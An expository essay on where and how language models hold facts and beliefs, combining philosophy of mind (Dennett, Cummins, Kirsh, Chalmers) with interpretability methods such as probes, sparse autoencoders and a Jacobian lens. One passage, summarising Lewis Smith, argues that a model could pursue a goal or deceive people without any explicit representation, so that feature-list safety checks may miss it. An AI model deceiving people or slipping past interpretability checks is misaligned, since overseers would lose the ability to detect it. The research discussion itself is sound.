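# Explicit, implicit and tacit representation of beliefs in network weights and activations

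## Weights, activations and the text in front of the model

A large language model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. A good model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, although its programmers never wrote that answer down and the program has no list of capitals to consult. The information is somewhere in the numbers. People dispute whether it counts as "knowledge" or "belief", and part of the dispute depends on older distinctions from the philosophy of mind. A system represents a fact explicitly when an identifiable part of it carries the fact and the system can read that part. It represents a fact implicitly when the fact only follows from what it represents explicitly. It represents a fact tacitly when the way it works justifies attributing the fact to it, though no separate part of it carries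 the fact.

Philosophers and computer scientists were already having this dispute in the 1980s and 1990s, when they argued over whether small neural networks, which have no written rules, could know rules. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) extends that argument to today's models. The dispute now also matters in practice, because engineers want to find and correct wrong facts in a model and to tell an honest mistake from a deception. Both tasks depend on where a model holds its information and in what form.

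### From text to prediction

The program cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe these vectors as generic at the start and more specific to their context as they pass through the layers, the successive stages of the network. For example, in a sentence about a student who chose a class because it was easy, the vector for "it" comes to carry the information that "it" refers to the class.

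Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. At every position, several attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the current position and all earlier ones are, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to their relevance. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention lets information from "Tower" reach the position of "in", where the model predicts what comes next. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

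Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own output to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is what attention adds and f is what the feed-forward block adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through which the components of a standard model communicate across layers and positions. So if a middle layer's weights hold a fact, they can affect the answer only by adding something to this sum.

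After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. As *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes, the program then samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one. It adds the token to the text and starts again. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

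### Three places where a fact can lie

The weights are the numbers in all these matrices. During training on an enormous body of text, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights are the same for every question the model receives. The activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text: the residual stream, the outputs of the attention heads, and the values inside the feed-forward blocks. (The proportions that an attention head computes are often called "attention weights", but they are activations, since they depend on the text.) The third place is the text itself, the tokens in the context window. It includes the model's own earlier output, because each new token joins the text for the next pass.

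Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model can get the answer only from its weights. Given "In this novel the capital of France is Lyon. In the novel, the capital of France is", the text supplies an answer that conflicts with the one in the weights. The activations at the last position determine which city the model predicts, and they may well carry information about both.

The weights and the text together determine the activations completely, and randomness enters only when the program samples a token. Deployed systems usually cache the activations of earlier tokens to save time, but they could recompute them from the weights and the text. A forward pass therefore adds no information to what the weights and the text already contain, but it changes which information the next step of the computation can use. This means that measuring the amount of information cannot settle the question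 of representation, which depends on what form the information takes and what uses it.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is what carries the content. A printed sentence and a spoken one can share the content that Paris is the capital of France but have different vehicles, ink and sound. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, adds that a representation can be wrong, and that many theorists require something to use it. In his example, an onlooker can tell a tree's age from the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree uses the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree.

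The distinction between content and vehicle also clears up a confusion in research on neural networks, where "feature" sometimes means a dog's head in a picture and sometimes the part of the network that responds to dogs' heads. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, classes the first as content and the second as vehicle, and suggests that the vehicle could be the activations of particular units or directions in activation space. The vehicle is even easier to identify for a fact in the context window, where it is the tokens, but it is hard to identify for a fact stored in the weights.

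### Two facts in one matrix

We can see why with a memory small enough to check by hand. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) defines a linear associative memory as a matrix that stores a mapping from input vectors to output vectors, with retrieval by scores. Let the inputs be France = (1, 0) and Japan = (0.6, 0.8), and the outputs be Paris = (0.8, 0.6) and Tokyo = (0.6, −0.8).

To store a pair, one takes the outer product: every number in the output times every number in the input. Paris with France gives a matrix with rows (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0). Tokyo with Japan gives rows (0.36, 0.48) and (−0.48, −0.64). Adding the two gives the whole memory:

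row 1: (1.16, 0.48)
row 2: (0.12, −0.64)

To query the matrix, one multiplies it by an input and compares the resulting vector with each output by taking their dot product.

| Input | Vector that comes out | Score for Paris | Score for Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1.16, 0.12) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Japan | (1.08, −0.44) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Both facts come back correctly. Softmax over the two scores would give the right city a probability of about 60 per cent. The wrong city scores 0.6 because the vectors for France and Japan overlap by that amount (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8), so a query about one partly activates the memory of the other. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) points out that recall has no errors when the inputs are unit vectors at right angles to one another. With Japan at (0, 1), the wrong city would have scored zero.

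The fact about France contributes only to the first column of the matrix, where it is added to the fact about Japan. The 1.16 is 0.80 from France and Paris plus 0.36 from Japan and Tokyo, and the 0.12 is 0.60 minus 0.48. If someone subtracts 0.36 from the top left entry, hoping to change only the fact about Japan, France's score for Paris falls from 1.0 to 0.71 and Japan's score for Tokyo falls from 1.0 to 0.87. Nobody could tell from the four numbers alone which pairs were stored. The input (0, 1), which was not stored, scores 0.8 for Tokyo and 0 for Paris, as if it were also a country whose capital is Tokyo.

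In real neural networks, individual weights do not generally match facts or rules one to one. Budding contrasts this with a database that has an entry reading "Paris is the capital of France". In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) worked out how many random associations a single matrix can hold if every input must score its own output above all the others. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, the maximum number p satisfies p log p = d²/2 when d is very large. At d = 1,000, that formula gives about 46,000 associations in a million entries. The matrices that reach the limit raise each correct score barely above its competitors, while simply adding up outer products stores markedly fewer associations. The limit also depends on what counts as retrieval, as *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) shows, so "the matrix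 contains this fact" always means "the matrix passes this test for it".

Language models aren't built by adding outer products of countries and capitals, but the toy is closer to a trained network than it looks. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues on linear layers, the plain matrix multiplications inside a network. After training by gradient descent, the standard method, such a layer behaves like its starting matrix plus a memory that pairs every training input with the error signal at that step. This sum has the same form as the one above, but its terms are corrections, and a fact such as France's capital may depend on a great many of them. Whether the feed-forward blocks of real models store facts like an associative memory is an empirical question, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tests by rewriting single facts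 in the weights.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. For example, to test whether a model's activations encode that the subject of a sentence is plural, they run many sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe on those activations and the correct answers. Then they test it on sentences that were not used in training. If the probe classifies these accurately, the activations carry the information.

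Millière and Buckner set two conditions for a representation. It must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in its further processing. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met. In the toy memory, for example, a probe can find a real difference that the retrieval step hardly uses. The first number of the output vector is 1.16 for France and 1.08 for Japan, so a probe that sees only that number and answers "France" above 1.12 and "Japan" below is always right. Yet if France's 1.16 is replaced with Japan's 1.08, Paris still scores higher than Tokyo, by 0.94 to 0.55. Replacing the second number instead, 0.12 with −0.44, changes the answer to Tokyo, by 1.05 to 0.66.

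Researchers therefore follow up a probe with an intervention of this kind. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations damaged its ability to match verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that the model relied on that information. Probes for truth have been less successful. According to the same survey, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes were presumably detecting something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

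A probe also takes only activations as input, so it cannot detect a fact that is stored in the weights but leaves no trace in the activations for a given text.

### Two theories of belief

According to the representational theory, a person believes that Paris is the capital of France when they have an internal representation with that content and it plays the right role in their mind, so that they can use it to reason and decide what to do. According to the dispositional theory, they believe it when they have a certain pattern of dispositions, such as to say so when asked, to be surprised by evidence against it, and to take the train to Paris when they have business in the French capital. On this theory, internal states matter only insofar as they produce that pattern.

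The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the difference between dispositionalism and representationalism with an imaginary alien who settles in the United States, practises tax law and follows football. Nobody knows what is inside his head. A dispositionalist can credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines without knowing this, while a representationalist has to suppose that he has suitable representations. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, write that the classic literature attributed beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on a sufficiently dispositional view or in a derivative sense, and they think language models challenge that assumption. Philosophers also distinguish a belief that is active at the moment from one that a person merely holds. This looks much like the difference between activations and weights.

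A fact that a model holds only in its weights raises three questions. The first is whether the fact is represented there. The little matrix gives the right answer about France, but no entry belongs to France alone, so either one set of numbers can be the vehicle for many contents or nothing represents the fact until a query produces the vector (1.16, 0.12). The second is whether the model believes the fact. A representationalist must first settle the question about the vehicle, whereas a dispositionalist will want to know how the model behaves across many questions and tasks. The third is whether the model can lie about the fact. If the forward pass fails to bring the fact from the weights into the activations, the model may give a wrong answer. A liar is usually understood to believe that what they say is false, so whether that answer is a lie depends on whether a fact that played no part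 in producing it can count as a belief.

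## Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Whether the little matrix represents the capital of France before anyone queries it depends on how strictly we define representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation in his 1983 essay "Styles of Mental Representation" because he thought cognitive scientists had focused too much on one of them.

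### Dennett's three styles

Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes Dennett's definition of the explicit style of representation, which sets three conditions. The system must contain a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string, in a place where it can affect what the system does. The object's elements must have an interpretation, as words do, and the system must have some mechanism for reading the object. A printed page can meet the second condition, but it needs a reader to meet the third.

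Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears. It implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never considered the matter. The definition applies even if the system couldn't work out the conclusion, so a system that stores the axioms of arithmetic implicitly represents theorems that nobody has proved. One remedy is to count only what follows within a limited number of inference steps, but then someone has to choose the limit.

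Dennett explains the tacit style with a pocket calculator. It answers 4 when given 2 + 2, but it contains no rule that 2 + 2 = 4 which it could look up. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and various interim results. Engineers arranged the circuits in between to conform to the rules of arithmetic, but the calculator does not explicitly represent those rules, and they do not follow from anything it does explicitly represent. Spitzer points out that a calculator with a lookup table would differ, because it would use the entries as representations. On her account, a tacit representation is whatever gives the system its disposition without the system consulting it.

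Spitzer also defends the view that tacit representations really are representations. She uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, in which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. She argues that the calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, and that their designers gave them that function. The claim about information is the weaker half of the argument. Dretske's first approximation is that a state carries information about a property when the property reliably causes the state, as fire causes smoke. Sums don't cause the calculator's wiring, which stays the same whatever anyone types in, so Spitzer is relying on an everyday sense of "information". William Ramsey denies that anything tacit in this way should be called a representation.

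Authors mean different things by "tacit". Ramsey uses "tacit representation" for the notion he attacks. For Martin Davies, tacit knowledge of a rule requires a certain causal structure behind the behaviour that fits the rule. William Lycan's tacit beliefs are closer to what Dennett calls implicit, since a person has never thought about them but would readily accept them. Psychologists often call knowledge implicit when people can't put it into words, which Steiner warns against confusing with the question about representation. Much of what the human visual system processes never reaches consciousness, but some part of the brain may still represent it explicitly.

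### The queen that comes out early

Dennett also tells of a chess programmer who complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program, which represented a great deal explicitly, represented nothing close to a rule about moving the queen early.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks where such information could be, and first sets aside an uninteresting possibility. A chess program's text might never mention queens, while the running program regularly writes "deploy the queen" into its memory because it has a rule about deploying the highest-rated piece. The representation is then explicit, but it is in the memory rather than the text. Similarly, a fact that nobody can find in a language model's weights may still appear in its activations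 when it runs.

A running program could also hold information in the order in which it does things, without writing it down. Cummins calls such information control-implicit. His example is a system that diagnoses faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, though no entry in its memory states this. A chess program could develop a habit of bringing its queen out early in the same way. It might consider the pieces from lowest to highest rated, and move on to a higher piece only when no lower one offers a good enough move. If its test for a good move favours aggression, few opening moves pass, and it gets to the queen far too soon.

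Information can also be domain-implicit, meaning that it is partly in the surroundings. Someone who follows the directions "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" arrives at Cummins's house, though the directions neither state its location nor logically imply it. Given two such sets of directions, nobody could tell whether they led to the same house without walking the routes or tracing them on a map. So domain-implicit information isn't implicit in Dennett's sense. In the chess case, the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.

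Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that even this program believes it should deploy its queen early, because executing a rule is different from representing it. A program that represents a rule in memory can use it as a premise and revise it in the light of evidence, but one that merely executes the rule can do neither. It has the rule only as a rubber band has the rule "if pulled, then stretch". Cummins accepts that the executed rule is information in the system, and he thinks explanations in cognitive science rest mostly on information of this kind, but he does not count it as "even tacit knowledge or belief".

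### Kirsh on the cost of getting information out

Dennett and Cummins mostly ask what the system contains and what reads it. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposes that a representation encodes information more explicitly for a given creature the less computation that creature needs to extract it. The numeral 5 and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" stand for the same number, but most people must calculate to get from the phrase to the number, while someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can retrieve it at once. So explicitness comes in degrees, and the same marks on paper can be more explicit for one reader than for another.

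According to Steiner's summary, Kirsh also proposed a strict test, under which a system must be able to read an explicit symbol in constant time, that is, within a fixed time limit. Critics objected that hardly any natural-language sentence would pass. Kirsh uses the example "Police police police police police", which is grammatical and repeats one familiar word, but which most readers cannot work out without effort. A sentence in plain language is therefore not necessarily explicit.

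The philosopher Andy Clark took a similar line and added a second scale for how many different uses the system can make of the information. Steiner rejects this approach because it confuses information that a system can access with information that it is accessing. On his definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given moment if a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content occurs in it then. Each of the structure's parts may also belong to other structures, as long as the whole structure doesn't coincide completely with any one of them. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but still treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

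### Four cases in a language model

These definitions are older than today's language models, so the verdicts below apply them to cases they were not written for.

| Case | Dennett | Cummins | Kirsh | Steiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit if easy to parse | Explicit |
| A direction in activations that a linear probe reads | Explicit if later layers read it | Explicit if the model can use it | Explicit if later layers can extract it cheaply | Explicit if its function is to carry that content |
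| A fact recoverable only by running the model | Tacit | Inexplicit, in what the system executes | Fairly explicit by speed alone | Not explicit |
| A consequence the model has never computed | Implicit if the premises are explicit | Not known until inferred | Less explicit the longer the derivation | Not explicit |

A sentence in the prompt is the easiest case to classify. If the prompt contains "The library closes at six", the tokens are a structured object with an interpretation, and attention reads them, so the sentence is explicit. Dennett's and Kirsh's accounts differ when the closing time has to be calculated. If the sentence is "The library closes at the fifth root of 3125", Dennett would still call the sentence explicit but the closing time implicit. On Kirsh's scale, the closing time becomes gradually more explicit during the forward pass, as the layers do more of the calculation.

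A linear probe multiplies an activation vector by a fixed list of numbers and adds up the results. If a probe can read the direction in activations, the information is easy for the researcher who trained the probe to extract, but the probe isn't part of the model. In the two-fact matrix, a probe could tell France from Japan by a number that made almost no difference to the answer. Dennett's condition about reading requires a mechanism inside the system, so "explicit" here has to mean explicit to the model, and a successful probe is only evidence for that. It is some evidence because the feed-forward blocks begin with the same kind of multiplication, so a later layer could in principle read whatever a linear probe reads. Whether it does depends on its weights, and an intervention can test it.

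Even "explicit to the model" can be ambiguous, as Cummins's chess program shows. A copy of the program may be stored on disk as a string of symbols, but the interpreter, the software that runs the program, reads that string, and the chess system never does. A language model's weights are also stored in a file, and the software that runs the model reads them as numbers. It cannot read "Paris is the capital of France" out of them, so the fact is not explicit even to that software. Activations raise a similar problem at a smaller scale, because one layer may read what another has written although it never appears in the model's output. So it is best to name the reader, as in "explicit to a later layer" or "explicit to whatever produces the model's reports".

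The sharpest disagreement is over a fact that can be recovered only by running the model. Steiner notes that knowledge stored in connection weights but not currently in use is not explicit on the classical view, which requires a distinct physical symbol, but is explicit on the view that explicitness depends on ease of access. A forward pass uses the same number of layers whatever fact the prompt asks for, so recall looks quick by Kirsh's standard. But a pocket calculator is also quick, and if speed were enough, the truths of arithmetic would be explicit in its circuits. Kirsh may have an answer, since Steiner reads him as still requiring a physically distinct symbol. Clark's second scale also helps. If a model produces a fact for one wording of a question but not for others, the information is easy to access in one way but has few uses.

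Dennett's verdict is less firm than it looks. Arithmetic suits the tacit style because a general procedure can generate every sum, but no procedure generates the capital of France from anything else. A network that gets arbitrary facts right must have retained something about each of them from training, so it resembles Spitzer's calculator with a lookup table. But the entries of a lookup table are separate, while in the matrix both of the numbers that hold the fact about France also hold part of the fact about Japan. Steiner's definition excludes only complete overlap, where two contents have exactly the same vehicle, which he expects to be common in connection weights. Two facts in a real network might share only some of their weights, in which case his objection from overlap would not apply. Researchers can investigate how much the facts share by changing one and checking the others.

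Dennett's scheme has no place for some consequences that a model hasn't computed. Suppose that a prompt states that Marta's shop is on the same street as the library and that the library is on Elm Street. Once the model has the prompt, it implicitly represents that the shop is on Elm Street, even if it never combines the two facts. Now suppose that the model learned both facts in training and the prompt mentions neither. If the weights represent them only tacitly, the consequence doesn't follow from anything explicit, so it isn't implicit. It is tacit only if the model is disposed to give the right answer when asked. If the model can't combine the two facts, the consequence fits none of the three styles. This wouldn't surprise Cummins, who holds that an amateur who knows only that unplugged appliances don't start must still figure out that the plug needs checking, whereas an expert who has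 the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug" already knows what to do.

### Does interpretability assume that everything is explicit?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts. Many use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They label each direction, for example "Arabic text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that much of this work rests on the assumption that whatever a model represents, it represents explicitly.

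Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions. He distinguishes this from the strong claim that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions. If each direction also has a single meaning that a human can understand, a long enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely. Smith thinks researchers assume the strong claim when they notice that a model can recall facts for which they have found no direction and conclude that there must be vastly more directions to find, which follows only if networks can hold facts in no other way.

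His argument against the strong claim comes from Dennett. Suppose a player decides on a move by consulting an inner picture of the board. Something must then use that picture to decide on a move, which is much the same problem as before. If every step required another explicit representation, the explanation would never end, so at some point the system must simply do the right thing without consulting anything. A network might therefore follow the rule for how a knight moves through many small circuits and heuristics, with no part that represents the rule. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of a game. If it prefers one move to another because a deep search gave that move a better average result, it may represent its choice without representing the reason anywhere.

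This matters for safety because some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check whether any of them is dangerous. Smith argues that animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal anywhere, and that a model might pursue a goal or deceive people in the same way. He thinks this undermines guarantees that rest on a complete list, but not the search for examples of bad behaviour, which can succeed whenever the relevant representation is explicit.

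The regress argument shows that some processing must be tacit, but not how much. The regress could stop at the multiplications inside each layer, which nobody expects to represent anything, and every fact and goal of interest could still have its own direction. The AlphaZero example is a clear case of a reason that has no particular location, but the search there is a conventional program outside the network, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. So his argument shows that a model's ability to do something doesn't imply that some direction represents it, but experiments are needed to tell whether a particular fact is tacit.

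Smith later thought he should have made the argument more confidently. He wrote that the regress had probably always been fatal to the version in which each direction has one human meaning, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to ask how the feature understands the concept. He found it more defensible to claim that directions are the network's main internal format while staying neutral about their meaning, though he remained sceptical of that too. He thought the strong view had by then lost much of its influence, and that people were using sparse autoencoders to explore and debug models. He considered the point about tacit representation the most durable part of what he had written, and said it came almost straight from Dennett.

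One commenter wondered why Dennett's point needed arguing. Smith answered that the opposite view, that thoughts are something like sentences in an inner language, is old and still attracts many people. Another commenter doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a network whose computation doesn't consist of directions from one whose directions humans can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function in the computation that doesn't fit the description in terms of directions would count against the strong claim, and he cited evidence that some features need more than one dimension. The second commenter had also tested steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and had found that many concepts didn't steer well. The commenter took this as weak evidence against the strong claim, since it suggested that the model doesn't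 represent those concepts as directions. But steering can also fail because the researchers picked the wrong direction.

One reply suggested defining the explicit/tacit distinction by a mathematical measure of how hard a task is to learn. Smith objected that difficulty is a property of the task, whereas the distinction concerns how a system performs it. One program could rank chess moves by a stated rule, another by search and a third with a neural network, and all three might play equally well.

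## Occurrent belief, standing belief and the disposition to form a belief

A system may hold a fact explicitly or tacitly, and in either case it may or may not be using the fact at a given moment. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, since it would be odd to say that they lose the belief every night and regain it every morning. Philosophers call this lasting kind of belief a standing belief, or a dispositional belief. If someone wakes the sleeper and asks for the capital of France, the belief becomes active, or occurrent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the sleeper example and suggests calling the active state a "judgment", so that "belief" can keep its lasting sense.

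Mandelbaum and Ballarini connect the distinction with the view that beliefs are representations, on which a belief is occurrent while its content is activated, for instance in working memory, and standing while its content is only stored. They add that how easily a person recalls a standing belief depends on the belief and on the prompt. A person who can't name the capital of Australia when asked directly, but picks it at once from a list of cities, may have had the belief all along.

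### What makes a state occurrent

Philosophers seldom define the word "occurrent" when they use it. In "Occurrent States" (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2018), Gary Bartlett identifies and rejects two accounts that they tend to take for granted.

A belief can guide action without being conscious, which counts against the account that equates occurrent states with conscious states. A driver absorbed in conversation may take her usual exit because she believes it leads home, without giving it any thought. The other account treats standing states as dispositions and occurrent states as their manifestations, as shattering manifests a glass's fragility. But a belief that the road is icy can manifest itself in braking, and braking isn't a belief. Occurrent thoughts also bring dispositions of their own, so having dispositions doesn't set standing states apart. Someone thinking of Paris, for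 example, is disposed to answer "Paris" if asked what is on their mind.

Bartlett proposes instead that occurrent states are active states. This suits a language model better than an account based on consciousness, because researchers can look for activity in a network without first settling whether it is conscious. They still have to say what counts as activity. It can't be enough that the numbers holding a fact are used in a calculation. In the two-fact matrix, a query about Japan also uses the numbers that hold the fact about France, so by that standard it would make the belief about France occurrent. In a large network, almost any question would activate almost everything the network had stored.

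### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but they would deny it without hesitation. Mandelbaum and Ballarini use this as an example of tacit belief. The belief that he wasn't president can't be occurrent or standing, since they have never had the thought, but it follows easily from other things they believe.

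Robert Audi's "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) distinguishes a dispositional, or standing, belief, which a person has formed and kept, from a disposition to believe, where the person has not formed the belief but would if they considered the matter. Someone who has raised their voice in a noisy room may have no belief about how loudly they are talking until the matter comes up, though they would then agree at once that they were talking loudly. In computer terms, an occurrent belief is roughly like a number on the screen, a standing belief is like a number saved in a file, and a disposition to believe is like a total that the computer has never calculated, though it has all the figures.

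Whether someone has a standing belief or only a disposition to form one affects what it can explain about their behaviour. If Anna believes that the shop closes at six, she may hurry at half past five without anyone mentioning the shop. If she has only seen information from which she could work out the closing time, she may stroll past and realise when it closes only when a friend asks.

William Lycan's essay "Tacit Belief" (1986) is about what could make a proposition someone has never considered one of their beliefs. The obvious test, whether they would readily agree with it, is too broad. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 3 will agree after a moment that the answer is 51, but they have worked out something new. If working it out makes no difference, a patient person already believes every sum they could ever check. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's requirement that the content be easy to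 derive excludes the long sums, but, as with implicit representation, someone has to choose a limit. Audi's view needs no such limit, but it implies that we don't believe a great many things we would never dispute.

Some states influence behaviour without being beliefs or even dispositions to believe. Stephen Stich called them subdoxastic in "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978). In one experiment he discusses, men preferred photographs of a woman that had been retouched to enlarge her pupils, though they did not notice the pupils. Their visual systems must have registered the size, but the men could not report it. Stich thought such states differ from beliefs because people ordinarily have no conscious access to them and because they are largely cut off from inference. For example, suppose a speaker's language system uses a grammatical rule r, and the speaker comes to believe that if r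 is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. An ordinary belief in r would lead the speaker to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the rule in the language system does not.

Researchers can test this in a language model by checking whether information that guides one task is also available for answering an unrelated question that requires it. Information that is available only for the first task is not available in the way a belief is.

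### Chalmers's mapping

Chalmers wants to explain AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes, such as believing, desiring or supposing that something is the case. He places occurrent attitudes in a neural network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. He offers this as a rule of thumb, without argument, in two parenthetical remarks in a paper he calls a rough draft.

The mapping matters for his proposal of thought logging, in which a logger would use computational facts about a system, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, to produce a running list of its attitudes. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A log of active concepts would not be enough, because if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may represent "kill humans"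 or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition does not determine the attitude, since a system can have the same proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition. A person may also assert a proposition without judging it true.

Chalmers finds that no existing method can produce such a log. Probes require a researcher to choose each proposition in advance and to know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but these mostly represent concepts rather than whole propositions. Written reasoning comes in sentences, but it can omit or misstate what caused the answer. He describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues that comes closer to recovering whole propositions. One probe identifies names in a text, such as Greg, another identifies countries, such as Italy, and a third determines which name the model has bound to which country. Together they recover the proposition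 that Greg lives in Italy, but the researchers still have to choose which kinds of fact to look for.

An activation is at best a candidate for an occurrent attitude, but the mapping requires activations to contain attitudes simply because they are active. A network computes values at every layer and position, and later steps hardly use some of them, as in the two-fact matrix. Others affect the output but may serve only one narrow task, like Stich's grammatical rule. To tell whether an activation is an occurrent attitude, someone has to check what the rest of the network does with it.

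The weights would also have to be where lasting information is stored. This is true over the life of a model, but within a conversation the text stores much of the information. If a user mentions at the start that the library closes at six and asks about it an hour later, the model can answer, though its weights haven't changed. In between, the fact need not be active at the position where the model is writing. It stays in the text, and usually in cached activations as well, until attention retrieves it. The information therefore behaves like a standing belief for as long as the conversation lasts, and some of the activations serve as storage.

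Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed such changes while a model read stories. After each sentence they asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening the story was, along with other emotions. In one story the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there. Linear probes predicted the ratings from activations recorded when the model had read only the story and no question. Adding a direction for an emotion to the activations also shifted the ratings. The activations therefore carried information about the story's mood before the question, but it is harder to say whether the model had already judged the story to be sad. It may only have been ready to make that judgment when asked, in which case the probe detected the basis for a belief that the question brought about.

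Chalmers himself raises a third difficulty. If a system believes p, it arguably has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, so it has infinitely many beliefs. He suggests that a log could list only occurrent attitudes, list only the most significant attitudes, or answer queries. These remedies would shorten the log, but they don't determine which inactive propositions the system believes.

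But the mapping does not account for the computation needed to turn a disposition into an active state. "Paris is the capital of France" may need only recall. "Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese" needs recall and a trivial inference. "The capital of the country where Marta was born is on the Seine" needs several facts and a way of combining them, and a theorem of arithmetic may need a proof of a thousand lines. A model may be able to reach all four eventually, and the weights help determine whether it does. Audi would count only the first as a standing belief, provided that the model has formed it. A useful account of standing belief in a model would specify what the model needs to get from its weights to the answer, whether that is one forward pass, a page of written reasoning, or help from the user's next question.

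Chalmers also considers models whose answers change with the wording of the question. He suggests that such a model makes different judgments at different times without having a stable belief, like the people whom the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes as in between believing and not believing. On this view, a judgment in the activations need not reflect a standing belief.

### Which activations are in use

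Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for activations that a model could put into words, to separate those it can use freely from those that are merely present. They took the idea from global workspace theory, according to which people become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they took no position on whether the models have experiences.

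Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change in the activation vector h at one layer and position. They calculate how this change would affect the final vector at the same position and at later ones. They then average the effects over many positions and a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer, and compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for tokens, and norm is a rescaling step. The words with the highest scores are the ones that h, on average across contexts, disposes the model to say now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from whatever use the model makes of the concept in one prompt. The lens identifies active states by what they dispose the model to do, which supports Bartlett's refusal to treat "active" and "dispositional" as opposites.

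In the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's directions were typically active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations made up of a few such directions. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, yet it had a large effect on what the models reported. The researchers split the vector for a concept into its J-space part and the remainder, then separately swapped each part for its counterpart from another concept. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, which carried about 93 per cent of the variation, did so in 5 per cent.

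A concept could also be active without appearing in the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange", and the model went on copying correctly. Without this instruction, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens.

The most useful experiments for the mapping compared tasks that needed the same information. In one set, the model read a passage in Spanish. In another, it read text broken into lines of roughly equal length and had to measure that length to continue the pattern. The researchers then swapped the J-space direction for the information with an alternative, such as French for Spanish.

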